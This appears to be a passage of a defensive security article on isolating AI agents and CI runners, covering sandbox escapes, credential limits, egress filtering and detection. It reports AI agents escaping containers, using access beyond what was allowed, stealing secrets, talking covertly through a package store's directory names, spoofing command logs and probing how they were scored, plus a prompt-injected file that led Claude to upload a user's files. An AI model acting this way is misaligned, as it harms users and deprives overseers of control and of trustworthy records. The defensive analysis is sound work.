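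A shared folder can also carry an attack that runs later. A code repository contains Git settings, some of which can make Git start another program. Before version 0.50.0, Docker Sandboxes could run Git on the host with settings that an agent had changed inside the VM. The same danger arises whenever developers run agent-edited files, such as build scripts, on the host, and a stronger hypervisor can't prevent it.

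Network rules have similar gaps. Docker Sandboxes could restrict web traffic to approved sites but still forwarded lookups for any domain name. A program could therefore send data out by hiding it in the names it looked up, according to OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-12039* (2026).

An attacker can steal data from a VM through a site that its network rules allow. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork's VM allowed traffic to Anthropic's API because the agent couldn't work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now uses a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. SideKernel's network block makes an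 exception for the same API, so it needs an equivalent check.

### The Claude Cowork escape

On 23 July 2026, Accomplish AI published an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork called SharedRoot. Cowork was running code in a Linux VM on a Mac, and the researchers had connected one folder to it. After one short message, the agent left the sandbox and read and wrote files elsewhere on the Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the agent could reach SSH keys and cloud credentials, and that Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 users were exposed.

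Code in a Cowork session ran as an ordinary user in the VM. The researchers became root there through pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331), one of the year's page-cache flaws, and did not use a flaw in Apple's hypervisor. According to SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), guest root could then use a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system. Only the Mac user's own file permissions limited that access.

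The boundary that failed was between an ordinary user and root inside the guest. Cowork relied on that boundary to protect the rest of the Mac, even though the VM existed partly to contain a misbehaving agent. Anthropic had written in May that only the selected folder and Claude's settings folder were mounted, and "nothing else on the host is visible". The researchers reported that this was true for the session's ordinary user but not for root.

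Anthropic's May article also says that Cowork's VM had six main isolation mechanisms, only two of which would still work if an attacker became root in the guest. The limit on folders was evidently not one of those two. If the host had shared only the selected folder, the same kernel flaw would have given the attacker root in the VM but access to only that folder on the host. SOCRadar considers the broad connection to the host the most important condition for the attack and recommends sharing only the folders the user has chosen.

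The kernel flaw was already known when Accomplish AI made its announcement, but Cowork's guest kernel had not yet received a fix. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that the kernel's developers fixed the flaw in mid-June. ThreatCluster's *SharedRoot Vulnerability Allows Claude Cowork AI to Escape Sandbox on macOS* dates the CVE to 16 June and the first public exploit to 17 June, five weeks before the announcement. The SC Media UK article and TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* both call the flaw a zero-day, which normally means that no fix exists when an attacker uses it.

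Anthropic may not have had a patched kernel package to install. The guest ran Ubuntu 22.04, according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, and on 21 July Ubuntu still listed several of its kernels as vulnerable or awaiting a fix. Anthropic could instead have built a corrected kernel itself or blocked the faulty module. Restricting user namespaces in the guest would also have blocked the route the researchers used.

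According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. ThreatCluster, which summarises other outlets, says Anthropic treats the local sandbox as a convenience, not a security boundary. That is hard to reconcile with the May article, which presents the VM as limiting what a compromised Claude can reach. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of the attack by criminals, and the researchers did not establish whether it works on Windows.

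The next version of Cowork ran sessions in Anthropic's cloud by default. Anthropic creates a separate sandbox for each cloud session, enforces the network rules from outside the sandbox, and destroys it when the session ends. Users who run Cowork locally still depend on the VM's configuration.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that only shell commands and code written by Claude run in the VM, while the part of Cowork that communicates with the model and edits files in connected folders runs directly on the computer. Anthropic moved that part out of the VM because Cowork had been unusable whenever the VM failed to start. The VM also hides its activity from company security software on employees' computers, which detects only a single hypervisor process.

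### Were microVM services "not affected" by Copy Fail?

The day after Xint Code published Copy Fail, E2B's head of engineering wrote that the flaw did not affect the company's service (Srnka, 2026, *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*). E2B rents out sandboxes for AI agents and runs each one in its own Firecracker VM. Edera made a similar argument about Dirty Frag. Most of the companies making this argument sell VM-based isolation, so they benefit if customers think containers are unsafe.

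They are right on the main point, that Copy Fail can't spread from one VM to another. Bugcrowd, which doesn't sell sandboxes, also treated separate VMs as less urgent to patch. AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) states that Amazon doesn't consider containers a security boundary and doesn't use them to separate customers.

However, "not affected" can mean either that the exploit fails inside the guest or that it works there but doesn't compromise the host. E2B says its guest kernels don't include the faulty encryption module, in which case Copy Fail doesn't work even inside the sandbox. Many other microVMs run a standard distribution's kernel, where the exploit would make the attacker root in the guest. Edera acknowledges that a successful Dirty Frag attack on its own product gives the attacker root within their own VM. It also notes that after Copy Fail, Kata's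 users had to obtain or rebuild a guest image, test it and install it across their clusters.

Root in the guest may be harmless if the VM runs one job, holds no secrets and is deleted afterwards. In Cowork it was enough to reach the user's files, and on a host with nested virtualisation it could be the first half of a Januscape attack. It also matters if a customer reuses the VM for several jobs, because the jobs share its page cache. A saved copy of the running VM would include any altered pages, and every VM restored from it would start with them.

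The provider's other machines need updates too. Amazon created Firecracker, but AWS (2026) still published a schedule in May for patching services affected by Copy Fail and its variants. A customer told that a service is not affected should therefore ask whether the exploit works inside a sandbox, what an attacker with root could reach from there, and how soon the provider updates the guest and host kernels.

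## Single-use runners, credentials and network limits

An attacker who becomes root on a runner can take whatever the machine holds, stay for as long as the machine exists, and connect to anything its network allows. Operators can limit all three in advance, so that an attacker gains little even from a successful attack on the kernel.

### The life of an ephemeral runner

An ephemeral runner executes one job, after which the operator destroys it. GitHub (2021) introduced the option for self-hosted machines. If the runner is a VM, its life is usually as follows:

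1. A workflow adds a job to GitHub's queue. The operator's scaling software sees this and creates a VM from a prepared image.
2. The VM registers with GitHub as a runner that will accept one job.
3. GitHub sends it the job. If the runner doesn't pick the job up within 60 seconds, GitHub returns it to the queue.
4. The runner executes the job and reports the result.
5. GitHub removes the runner from its list, and the operator's software destroys the VM.

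According to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, the operator has to automate destroying the VM, since GitHub doesn't do it. If the automation fails, any program the job left running stays on the machine.

A runner normally registers with a token, which is valid for an hour according to Private DevOps' *Ephemeral CI runners on your own hardware*. An attacker who found this token could register another machine and receive the organisation's jobs on it. GitHub (2023) added just-in-time runners to avoid this. The scaling software requests a configuration from GitHub that works for one runner and one job, and the VM never holds the registration token.

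GitHub's documentation seems inconsistent about how well single use works. Its security guide warns that destroying a runner after each job "might not be as effective as intended", because nothing guarantees that the runner gets only one job. Its requirements page says that ephemeral runners have this guarantee. The warning probably concerns runners registered in the ordinary way, since GitHub may send them a second job before the operator shuts them down. An operator therefore needs to register the runner as ephemeral and also destroy the machine.

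A new container on a reused machine gives weaker protection than a new machine, because a page altered through a flaw such as Copy Fail can stay in the host's cache after the job ends. This also applies to ordinary pods created by the Actions Runner Controller, which GitHub recommends for ephemeral runners on Kubernetes.

### PyTorch's persistent runners

A persistent runner stays registered and executes its next job on the same machine. Operators who follow GitHub's default steps get a persistent runner, according to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*. In 2024, Adnan Khan, who later tested Cline's workflow, and John Stawinski of the security company Praetorian published research showing what an attacker can do with a persistent runner.

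In 2023 researchers examined PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library that ran some of its tests on persistent self-hosted machines. GitHub's default setting required a maintainer's approval only for people who had never contributed to the project. PyTorch accepted the researchers' correction of a typo in the documentation. Their next pull request ran on the project's machines without approval and left a remote-control program running there. They had root through sudo, so they didn't need a kernel flaw.

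Their own job had no valuable credentials, so they waited for one that did. A later job had a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access to the repository. They used it to delete the logs of their earlier jobs and to put Stawinski's name in the title of a PyTorch release.

The researchers also used the token to steal secrets that never reached the compromised machine. One workflow with valuable secrets ran only on GitHub's own runners, but they used the stolen token to start it with a script they had altered. This gave them two access tokens that together gave access to more than 93 repositories. In a similar attack, they took cloud keys that could be used to upload PyTorch releases. Running the sensitive job on a fresh machine did not protect its secrets, because a persistent runner elsewhere in the project had exposed a token with write access.

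Meta, which handled the report, paid a $5,000 bounty plus 10% for the delay. Another researcher had run code on a PyTorch runner earlier that year. PyTorch added several controls but chose not to require approval for every outside contributor. Praetorian says the wider research campaign produced dozens of reports and earned over $250,000 in bounties.

### Approval and separate pools

OWASP advises public projects with self-hosted runners to require approval every time for all external contributors. This would have held the second PyTorch pull request until a maintainer approved it. The maintainer has to read the test scripts and build settings as well as the program, since the runner executes those too. Approval becomes less reliable as the number of pull requests grows.

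A pull request can include its own version of the workflow file and request any runner available to the repository, as the researchers' pull request did. A reply in the GitHub community thread *Self-hosted runner security with public repositories* is therefore wrong to assure a user that forks can't run code on a machine if the project's workflows respond only to pushes.

Keeping outside code off the organisation's machines is safer. A project can run strangers' pull requests on GitHub's own runners and reserve self-hosted ones for reviewed code. If the tests need special hardware, the operator can set up a second pool of single-use machines that hold no secrets and can't reach the internal network.

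GitHub enforces such a division through runner groups, which an organisation can restrict to chosen repositories. GitHub (2022) added the option to restrict a group to particular workflows, noting that many organisations keep deployment secrets on their runners. With such a rule, a release machine can run the release workflow but not the same repository's test jobs. The groups should not share physical hosts unless a VM separates their jobs.

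An organisation can also control which events start a workflow. In March 2026 GitHub (2026) announced central rules that can forbid pull_request_target, the trigger used in the April attacks, across many repositories. GitHub says these rules have since entered public preview. A trial mode lists the jobs a rule would have blocked, so administrators can find legitimate workflows that depend on the trigger before enforcing the rule.

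By default, GitLab runs the pipeline for an outsider's merge request in the outsider's fork, so it doesn't use the original project's runners. A member of the original project can choose to run the pipeline in that project instead. GitLab also lets operators reserve "protected" runners for protected branches and tags, and its autoscaling software can replace a VM after one job.

Charmhub's *How to comply with security requirements* describes a package that manages GitHub runners and puts each one in its own single-use VM. The package also enforces repository settings intended to ensure that a trusted person has reviewed all the code.

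### What outlives the machine

Destroying a runner doesn't remove what its job wrote elsewhere. In the attack on TanStack, an outsider's job changed a cache that a release job later loaded. GitHub closed this route in its own cache service in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs started by events that need no write access to the repository can now read the main branch's cache but not change it.

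A job triggered by a colleague's push can still write to the cache, even if it has just installed a poisoned package. A newer setting, cache-mode, lets a project limit cache access for individual workflows and jobs. Neither measure covers a build cache that the organisation runs itself, so the operator has to give test jobs read-only access to that cache or keep a separate one for releases.

A compromise can spread further through a machine image, because every new runner starts as a copy of the image. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) described a misconfigured self-hosted runner at GitHub. Khan thought it very likely that an attacker could have used it to add malicious code to the base images of all GitHub's hosted runners. Each customer's single-use VM would then have been compromised before its job began. GitHub paid Khan $20,000 for the report. Operators should build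 images on machines that never run outside code, and should not give ordinary jobs permission to publish them.

Container registries carry a similar risk. A test job that is allowed to upload an image under a name such as "latest" can replace the image that other jobs download. Those jobs can avoid the replacement by requesting an image by its digest, a code calculated from the contents. GitHub similarly recommends referring to actions, the reusable steps in a workflow, by their full commit hash, because an action's owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, can move a version tag. The hash doesn't fix the versions of any other actions that the first one uses, but GitHub's March plans include a lock file that would.

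The software that creates runners is an even more valuable target. If it manages an organisation's runners with an ordinary access token, the token needs a scope that administers the whole organisation. A GitHub App, which gives the software its own identity, can do the same work with permission over self-hosted runners only. The software usually also needs cloud credentials to create and delete machines. If it runs as a container on the same node as the jobs, a job that takes over the kernel can steal all these credentials, so the software should run on a separate machine or cluster.

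### Root without a kernel flaw

Many CI jobs build container images, and the easiest way to allow this is to give them access to Docker's control socket on the host. Docker's main service normally runs as root and starts whatever containers its clients request, so a job with access to the socket can start a container that can change any file on the host. GitHub also warns that one job can use the socket to inspect other containers and run commands in them.

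A privileged container gives a job similar power more directly. The container's root user keeps every capability and can use the host's devices, including disks, and Docker doesn't apply its usual seccomp filter. Even patching the kernel within an hour does little to protect the host if the CI system runs jobs in privileged containers.

On Kubernetes, an administrator can forbid these settings for a group of workloads. Narasimha (2026) recommends the platform's "restricted" security standard in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a proposed design for running agents on Kubernetes. This standard rejects privileged pods, pods that join the host's namespaces, and pods that mount host directories. Narasimha calls these the most direct paths from a compromised pod to its node.

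Jobs that need Docker can run their own copy of it inside a VM. Docker's microVM sandbox for coding agents works this way. Docker deliberately gives the agent full control inside the VM, including sudo, but the agent can reach only what the user has shared from the host. Some projects can instead use a build tool that works without root, though it may need user namespaces, which administrators often restrict.

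### Credentials that are worth little

GitHub ranks the credentials a job can use to access repositories. The job's GITHUB_TOKEN comes first because it covers one repository and expires with the job. A deploy key comes second because it also covers one repository but doesn't expire with the job. GitHub App tokens come third, and an organisation can limit them to selected repositories. GitHub advises against classic personal access tokens and personal SSH keys because they give a job access to everything their owner can access. PyTorch's tokens gave nearly that much access.

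An attacker can misuse a job's token until it expires, so the operator should make the token read-only by default and add other rights only for the jobs that need them. A time limit on each job also helps, because the token stays valid while the job runs and an attacker may try to keep the job running.

Cloud keys are harder to limit because many projects store them as permanent secrets. OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity, lets each job get temporary credentials instead. The job asks GitHub for a signed statement that names its repository, branch and workflow. The cloud provider checks the signature and issues the credentials if the statement matches the operator's rules.

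The operator has to write these rules narrowly. If the rules accept any job in the organisation, an attacker in a minor project's test job can get the credentials that deploy the main product. If the rules accept only the release workflow on the main branch, the attacker's request fails, even with root on the runner.

Anyone who can change a GitHub repository can read all its ordinary repository secrets, usually by editing a workflow. GitHub's March plans include secrets tied to a particular branch or workflow, so a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive them.

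Cloud metadata services can undo this work, because a program on a cloud machine can usually get the machine's own credentials from them without being root. Blocking the service's address in the VM's firewall stops an ordinary user, but root can remove the block. It is safer to give the machine a cloud identity with almost no rights and grant individual jobs the other rights they need through OpenID Connect.

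Kubernetes has an equivalent problem, because by default it places a service-account token in every pod. Narasimha recommends turning this off for sandboxes, which rarely need to contact Kubernetes, and giving every agent its own identity with short-lived credentials.

The strongest protection for a secret is to keep it out of the sandbox. A proxy outside can add the key to approved requests, or a separate service can carry out the action. An attacker who gains root in the sandbox then has no key to steal, but can still send requests through the proxy. If the proxy accepts any request, the attacker can do almost everything the key allows. Anthropic lists checking requests at a proxy among the extra controls for high-security agents. A useful check might let an agent open a pull request but not merge one.

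### Outgoing connections

Most of the attacks on CI jobs in 2025 and 2026 ended with the job sending secrets to the attacker. In March 2026 GitHub acknowledged that its hosted runners could connect to any address on the internet. It announced a firewall that can limit traffic by domain and type of web request, and planned a preview for between September and December. The firewall sits outside the runner's VM, so an attacker with root inside cannot change it. Some other companies already sell a similar control. For example, Namespace's *Changelog #16* describes a list of permitted domains for its GitHub runners.

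Where network filtering rules run matters more than how detailed they are. dragonsreach.it recommends filtering like CargoWall's for GitHub jobs, in which small programs in the kernel intercept DNS requests and pass them to a filter. According to the site, an attacker who had altered a program could then not send credentials out at all. That holds only while the attacker doesn't control that kernel. If a job might gain root, the rules belong on the host outside its VM or on a separate network device.

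Even a firewall that root can't change has to permit some traffic. A GitHub runner has to contact GitHub to work, and Shai-Hulud 2.0 posted its victims' passwords in public GitHub repositories. An attacker can also print a secret in the build log in a disguised form that GitHub's automatic redaction doesn't recognise, and on a public project anyone can read the log. Network rules make theft harder and leave more evidence, but a job that handles outside code still shouldn't hold valuable secrets.

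Test jobs need the internet mainly to download packages. A package proxy is an internal server that downloads packages from public registries and passes them to the jobs, so the jobs don't need direct internet access. It can also hold back new versions for a few days, which would have kept many jobs from installing packages that attackers had just published. The proxy needs its own protection, since every job can contact it and it can contact the internet. OpenAI's agents misused such a proxy in July 2026. Jobs should have read-only access to the proxy, with a different credential for each job.

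### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes was built mainly for services that run as many identical copies. An agent needs one environment of its own, with files that remain between tasks, and may sit idle for hours. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) introduced Agent Sandbox, an open-source project that adds such environments to Kubernetes. The project reached version 1.0.2 by November 2026, and Red Hat (2026) offers its own build.

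Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the tool as an orchestrator. It creates and manages sandboxes but relies on a runtime such as gVisor or Kata Containers to isolate the code in them. An administrator installs the runtime on some nodes and gives it a name, called a RuntimeClass. If a pod's settings include that name, the node starts the pod with the stronger runtime; otherwise the pod normally starts as an ordinary container on the node's kernel.

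A developer can easily forget this setting, and the sandbox will still appear to work. The project's documentation therefore includes a rule that makes the cluster reject any sandbox that doesn't request gVisor. The example rule checks only Sandbox objects, so users with permission to create pods directly can bypass it unless the operator adds a similar rule for ordinary pods.

The large cloud providers support this to different degrees, according to Narasimha's comparison from late 2026:

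| Service | Stronger runtime | Network rules by domain name |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EKS | None managed by Amazon; the operator installs and patches gVisor or Kata | Needs additional software or a proxy |
| Azure AKS | Kata, on nodes that run Azure Linux | Paid add-on; may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second per pod |
| Google GKE | gVisor, with a managed version of Agent Sandbox | Available with Google's newer network system; at most 50 addresses per name |

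Rules by domain name matter because the addresses behind a name change. A rule that lists only addresses may suddenly block a package registry or allow a server that now belongs to someone else. Narasimha proposes a design that gives sandboxes no external access by default, but reports no tests of how well it stops attacks or how much it slows agents down.

According to Kubernetes (2026), starting a new pod takes about a second, which interrupts a conversation with an agent. Agent Sandbox can keep a warm pool of sandboxes that have already started and assign one in milliseconds. TechInformed's *Google launches Agent Sandbox for secure AI agents on Kubernetes* reports that Google's version starts up to 90% faster this way. The waiting sandboxes keep the software they started with, so an operator has to empty and refill the pool after a security update. Otherwise, the next users may receive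 a vulnerable sandbox, with an old guest kernel if the runtime is Kata.

The project's long-lived sandboxes also lose some of the benefit of single use. Storage can survive a restart, so an attacker who alters an agent's files may still have a foothold when the agent resumes. Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session. That suits CI jobs and short coding tasks, but an agent that works on a project for weeks needs to keep its files. For such an agent, the operator can at least give each user a separate sandbox and save reviewed work in a repository, so little is lost when the sandbox is replaced.

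### The same attack on two runners

Suppose a company has 20 projects, and a test job in a minor project installs a malicious package. The package exploits an unpatched kernel flaw and gains root within seconds. The job's token can read only that project's repository.

In the first case, the job runs in a container on a persistent machine that serves all 20 projects. The machine runs 150 jobs a day, and the company discovers the attack after three days, when 450 jobs have run under the attacker's control. In the second case, the job runs in a microVM that the operator destroys after ten minutes. The VM has no cloud permissions, cannot access a writable cache, and can reach only GitHub and a package proxy.

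| | Persistent shared runner | Single-use microVM |
|---|---|---|
| This job's code and token | Lost; the token expires with the job | Lost; the token expires with the job |
| Other projects' code and secrets | Lost for up to 450 later jobs, along with anything earlier jobs left behind | Safe |
| The machine's cloud credentials | Lost; the attacker can keep requesting new ones | None of value |
| Internal network | Open to the attacker wherever the runner can connect | Only the package proxy |
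| Published software | The attacker can alter any release built on the machine | Safe, unless someone uses this job's output |
| Clean-up | Rebuild the machine, replace every secret used there and check three days of releases | Remove the package and check what the job did |

The attacker becomes root just as easily in both cases. The microVM stops them from reaching the host, unless they can also escape it. The other differences come from settings the operator could get wrong. If the test job had a token that could publish packages, ten minutes would be plenty of time to infect the company's customers.

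Narrow cloud rights and an external firewall would also reduce the loss on the persistent machine, although an attacker would still get the secrets of later jobs. A company that can't yet replace its shared runners could start by moving its release jobs to a separate pool, since these jobs usually have the most valuable credentials.

### What single use costs

Every job on a single-use runner has to wait for a machine. For example, if a company runs 1,000 jobs a day and each VM takes 40 seconds to start and register, the waits total about 11 hours of machine time a day. A microVM may need far less time. A pool of waiting VMs removes most of the delay for developers, but the company pays for idle machines.

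Losing caches often adds more delay than slow starts. A persistent machine already has packages and partly built programs from earlier jobs on its disk, while a new one has to download or rebuild them. If each of the 1,000 jobs downloads 500 MB, the total is 500 GB a day. A package proxy and a read-only cache on the local network recover much of the lost time, and common packages can be part of the image. Saving more of each job's results makes later jobs faster, but also gives an attacker more places to plant something malicious for the next job.

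Single use makes kernel updates easier if the images are current. Aspect, which sells build systems, described its response to two of the spring's flaws in *CVE-2026-31431, CVE-2026-43284*. Amazon released a corrected base image on 5 May, six days after Copy Fail was published. Aspect's remote build machines used it automatically the next time they started. Customers using Aspect's standard CI images had to select a version from 9 May or later and replace any machines already running.

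An operator can replace runners every ten minutes and still depend on supporting systems that are harder to update. On Google's cloud, Aspect's clusters also held the shared build cache. Blocking the faulty module meant restarting every node, which typically took 15 to 30 minutes and emptied the cache, so later builds were slow until they had refilled it.

Someone also has to maintain the images and the scaling software. A runner's log files disappear with the machine, so GitHub recommends sending them to separate storage before using ephemeral runners in production.

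Operators often turn off the runner program's automatic updates in container images, because otherwise each new container would repeat the same update. GitHub then requires them to install every new version within 30 days and stops sending jobs if they don't. Operators therefore have to update the image regularly, but the host machine's kernel can still be out of date.

Small organisations may do better to rent single-use VMs than to run their own. GitHub cut the price of its hosted runners by up to 39% on 1 January 2026 and postponed a planned charge for self-hosted ones. GitHub maintains the hosted machines and their images, but the customer still has to choose which secrets each job receives.

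## Detecting a job that has gained root, and the OpenAI incident of July 2026

Destroying a runner after each job also destroys most of the evidence of an attack. If a malicious package gained root and nobody noticed, the next job may install the same package. Operators therefore need a record of what each job did, kept where the job can't change it, and a way to pick out the few jobs worth investigating.

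### Signs that a job has become root

Monitoring software on a Linux host collects events from the kernel, such as a program starting or opening a connection. It compares them with fixed rules or with the machine's usual behaviour. An escalation can leave several kinds of trace:

| What the defender watches | Suspicious example | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | A test job opens a type of socket it has never used before | Some exploits, such as GhostLock's, need only common calls |
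| Program starts | A root shell appears beneath a test job | The attacker may work inside a program that is already running |
| User IDs | A process changes from an ordinary ID to 0 without using sudo | The exploit may run a system program that normally becomes root |
| Memory | A running program's instructions differ from the published version | The check is costly, and the altered page may already be gone |
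| Network traffic | A job contacts an internal service it has no reason to use | The attacker may send data through a permitted site |
| Credentials | A runner's token lists secrets or appears at a new address | The attacker may make only the requests that the job normally makes |

An ordinary process normally gets user ID 0 only by starting a program that always runs as root, such as sudo. If a process has ID 0 and the sensor recorded no such start, a kernel exploit is a likely cause. This check could reveal an attack like GPUBreach, which overwrote the ID in kernel memory. Copy Fail alters one of those programs in the page cache and then runs it, so the check would not distinguish it from a user changing a password. The sensor might still notice the root shell that follows. Xint Code rates this kind of monitoring as partly effective because it detects the attacker's later actions but not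 the change to the page cache.

The check works best where jobs never need root. On GitHub's standard runners, every job has passwordless sudo, so root processes are routine. In a rootless container, a process can have user ID 0 while running under an ordinary user ID on the host, so the sensor has to record the host user ID.

Attackers usually want something beyond root, and getting it creates more evidence. Rapid7, which sells security monitoring, suggests watching data-processing jobs for unexpected reads of environment variables, metadata services, secret stores and internal interfaces. A secret store also keeps its own request log, which an attacker with root on the runner can't edit.

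### File scanners and the page cache

Xint Code says three kinds of scanner miss Copy Fail. Two of them check either a disk from outside the running system or container images in a registry, neither of which has changed. The third is a file-integrity monitor, such as AIDE or Tripwire, which compares a hash of each file with an earlier one.

Xint Code's conclusion about the third kind seems too broad. A monitor on the affected host normally reads files through the page cache, so by Xint Code's own explanation it should read the altered contents and calculate a different hash. It would still miss the attack if it skipped files whose date and size had not changed, or if the kernel had already dropped the altered page from the cache. A nightly scan is unlikely to catch a change that lasts a few minutes.

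Hashing the memory of running programs should work "in principle", according to Xint Code. But the sensor would need the correct hash for every version of every program on the host, and some programs legitimately change their own code as they run. Altered Python files are harder to catch because the interpreter that runs them is unaltered. Restarting the host destroys the evidence, so an investigator has to copy the memory first.

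### Monitoring a machine that root controls

An ordinary job can't stop a monitoring sensor that runs as root, but a job that gains root can stop it, change its settings, block its connections or delete its local logs. An attacker who controls the kernel can also alter the events the sensor receives, so that it keeps reporting normal activity.

The sensor should therefore send each event to another machine immediately. Nebula's GhostLock exploit took about five seconds, so a sensor that uploads its log once a minute could lose its record of the whole attack. The operator should also treat it as an alarm when a sensor stops reporting. Monitoring from outside a VM keeps working after an attacker takes over the guest's kernel, but it gives less detail. For example, a network device can record that the VM contacted a server, but not which program did so.

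Agents in OpenAI's evaluations of July 2026 tampered with records of their own actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found clear evidence of false command records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used AI classifiers that missed several cases, so the true number is probably higher. In one transcript, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run instead. METR saw only small tests of this technique.

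OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR says the transcripts it received contained altered outputs, though the two may be referring to different logs. Either way, the technique depended on replacing software that executed the agents' commands, so an operator should record commands outside any environment the agent might take over.

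Platformer quotes a Reuters report in which one unnamed person said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of OpenAI's models. Reuters could not establish whether those cases were linked to the July attack.

### Normal work that looks like an attack

A coding agent may read environment variables to find out why a build fails, list the running processes, and scan for the port its test server uses. It may download a program and run it immediately, or attach a debugger to another process. A security team would investigate any of these actions on a web server. An agent's work also changes with each task, unlike a nightly build, which does much the same thing every time, so the agent's past behaviour is a poor guide to what is normal.

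Even a small rate of false alarms can then hide the real attacks. Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 jobs a day, and one job a month gains root without permission. A rule detects that job 90% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

False alarms per month = 300,000 × 0.001 = 300

Share of alarms that are real = 0.9 ÷ (300 + 0.9) = 0.3%

Staff would have to investigate more than 300 alarms for each attack they found. If the rule wrongly flagged only 0.001% of jobs, it would raise about three false alarms a month, and 23% of alarms would be real.

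These rates are illustrative. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Xint Code's comparison of controls gives measured detection or false-alarm rates for privilege escalation on runners or agent hosts. An operator could measure both rates by running known exploits on test machines and counting the alarms that ordinary jobs cause.

The most useful detection rules cover actions that no legitimate job takes. For example, an operator can leave a fake credential on the machine and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. An agent exploring its surroundings might also try the credential, but the operator would probably want to know about that too.

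### OpenAI's evaluations and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own container, without unrestricted internet access. The agents could install software through OpenAI's internal package store, a JFrog product called Artifactory.

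OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the system prompts and automatic reviews that restrain OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors that read models' reasoning in much of the company's other work did not run on these evaluations.

From 8 July, agents used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and exchanged messages through its directory names. METR counted about 1,200 agents communicating this way, of which about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained root on at least one node and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion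 on 16 July, and OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* credits Hugging Face's near-real-time anomaly detection with catching it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

### A kernel flaw with a public exploit

On 19 July agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. They identified the kernel version of the machine they were running on, found a published exploit for CVE-2026-53362 and adapted it to that machine. OpenAI treats this attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise.

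The flaw is in the code that assembles outgoing IPv6 packets. When the kernel splits a large packet into fragments, it can reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) warns that an attacker can use the flaw to read and write kernel memory, bypass SELinux and escape from a container to root on the host.

The flaw had been public for at least 19 days. On 30 June AlmaLinux (2026), which makes a Linux distribution closely related to Red Hat's, warned that the fix and a deliberately incomplete exploit were already available, and offered a corrected kernel for testing. Red Hat released a fix for version 10.2 of its distribution on 2 July. OSV's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) dates the CVE record to 4 July and rates the flaw's severity at 7.8, the usual score for local privilege escalation.

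The researchers who reported the flaw published their full account on 20–21 July. Solar Designer noted that someone else had published an exploit by then. OpenAI doesn't say which exploit its agents found, which distribution the node ran or why it lacked the fix. OpenAI may have failed to install an available update, or it may still have been waiting for one.

The government's patching deadline came too late to prevent the incident. According to Kovacs, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August, 39 days after OpenAI's agents used it, and recommended patching by 30 August. Kovacs found no other reports of attackers using it.

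Red Hat and AlmaLinux suggested turning off user namespaces where nobody needed them, because the public exploit used one to get network rights. This may not block every exploit, because according to the researchers' announcement, which Solar Designer quotes, only the related IPv4 flaw (CVE-2026-53366) requires a user namespace.

### The events of 19 July

The agents escaped from the container of Artifactory, a supporting service they had already compromised. Strengthening only the agents' own sandboxes would not have protected the node if they could still take over Artifactory. Artifactory also needed a stronger sandbox, or a machine that held no valuable credentials.

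OpenAI's technical report gives these times for the day, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity requests linked to Artifactory's cloud roles |
| 14:43 | Agents steal CI tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on a worker node through the kernel flaw |
| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged pod in the cluster |
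| 17:11 | A clean-up removes pods and storage that agents created |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluations |

The 956 secrets included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for sensors used by OpenAI's monitoring tool. An attacker might be able to use sensor credentials to interfere with monitoring, but OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did so.

OpenAI writes that root on the node let the agents move through connected systems. But according to its timeline, the agents read the secrets 76 minutes before they used the kernel flaw. The CI tokens came from the files of a worker that was already compromised, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents gained access to it.

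A second group of agents may explain the difference. In a separate evaluation that day, agents running another unreleased model found a signing key left by earlier activity and used it to create administrator credentials for Artifactory. OpenAI next describes these agents' access to the cluster and to tokens for the secrets service, so the secrets might have been exposed even if OpenAI had patched the kernel.

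The use of credentials triggered the first alert, almost four hours before the kernel escalation. OpenAI mentions no alert from the kernel exploit. Responders began stopping the evaluations five hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. If they had done so within two hours, they could have prevented the theft of the secrets and the escalation. But at 12:03 they had evidence only of unusual requests and did not yet know how far the agents had spread.

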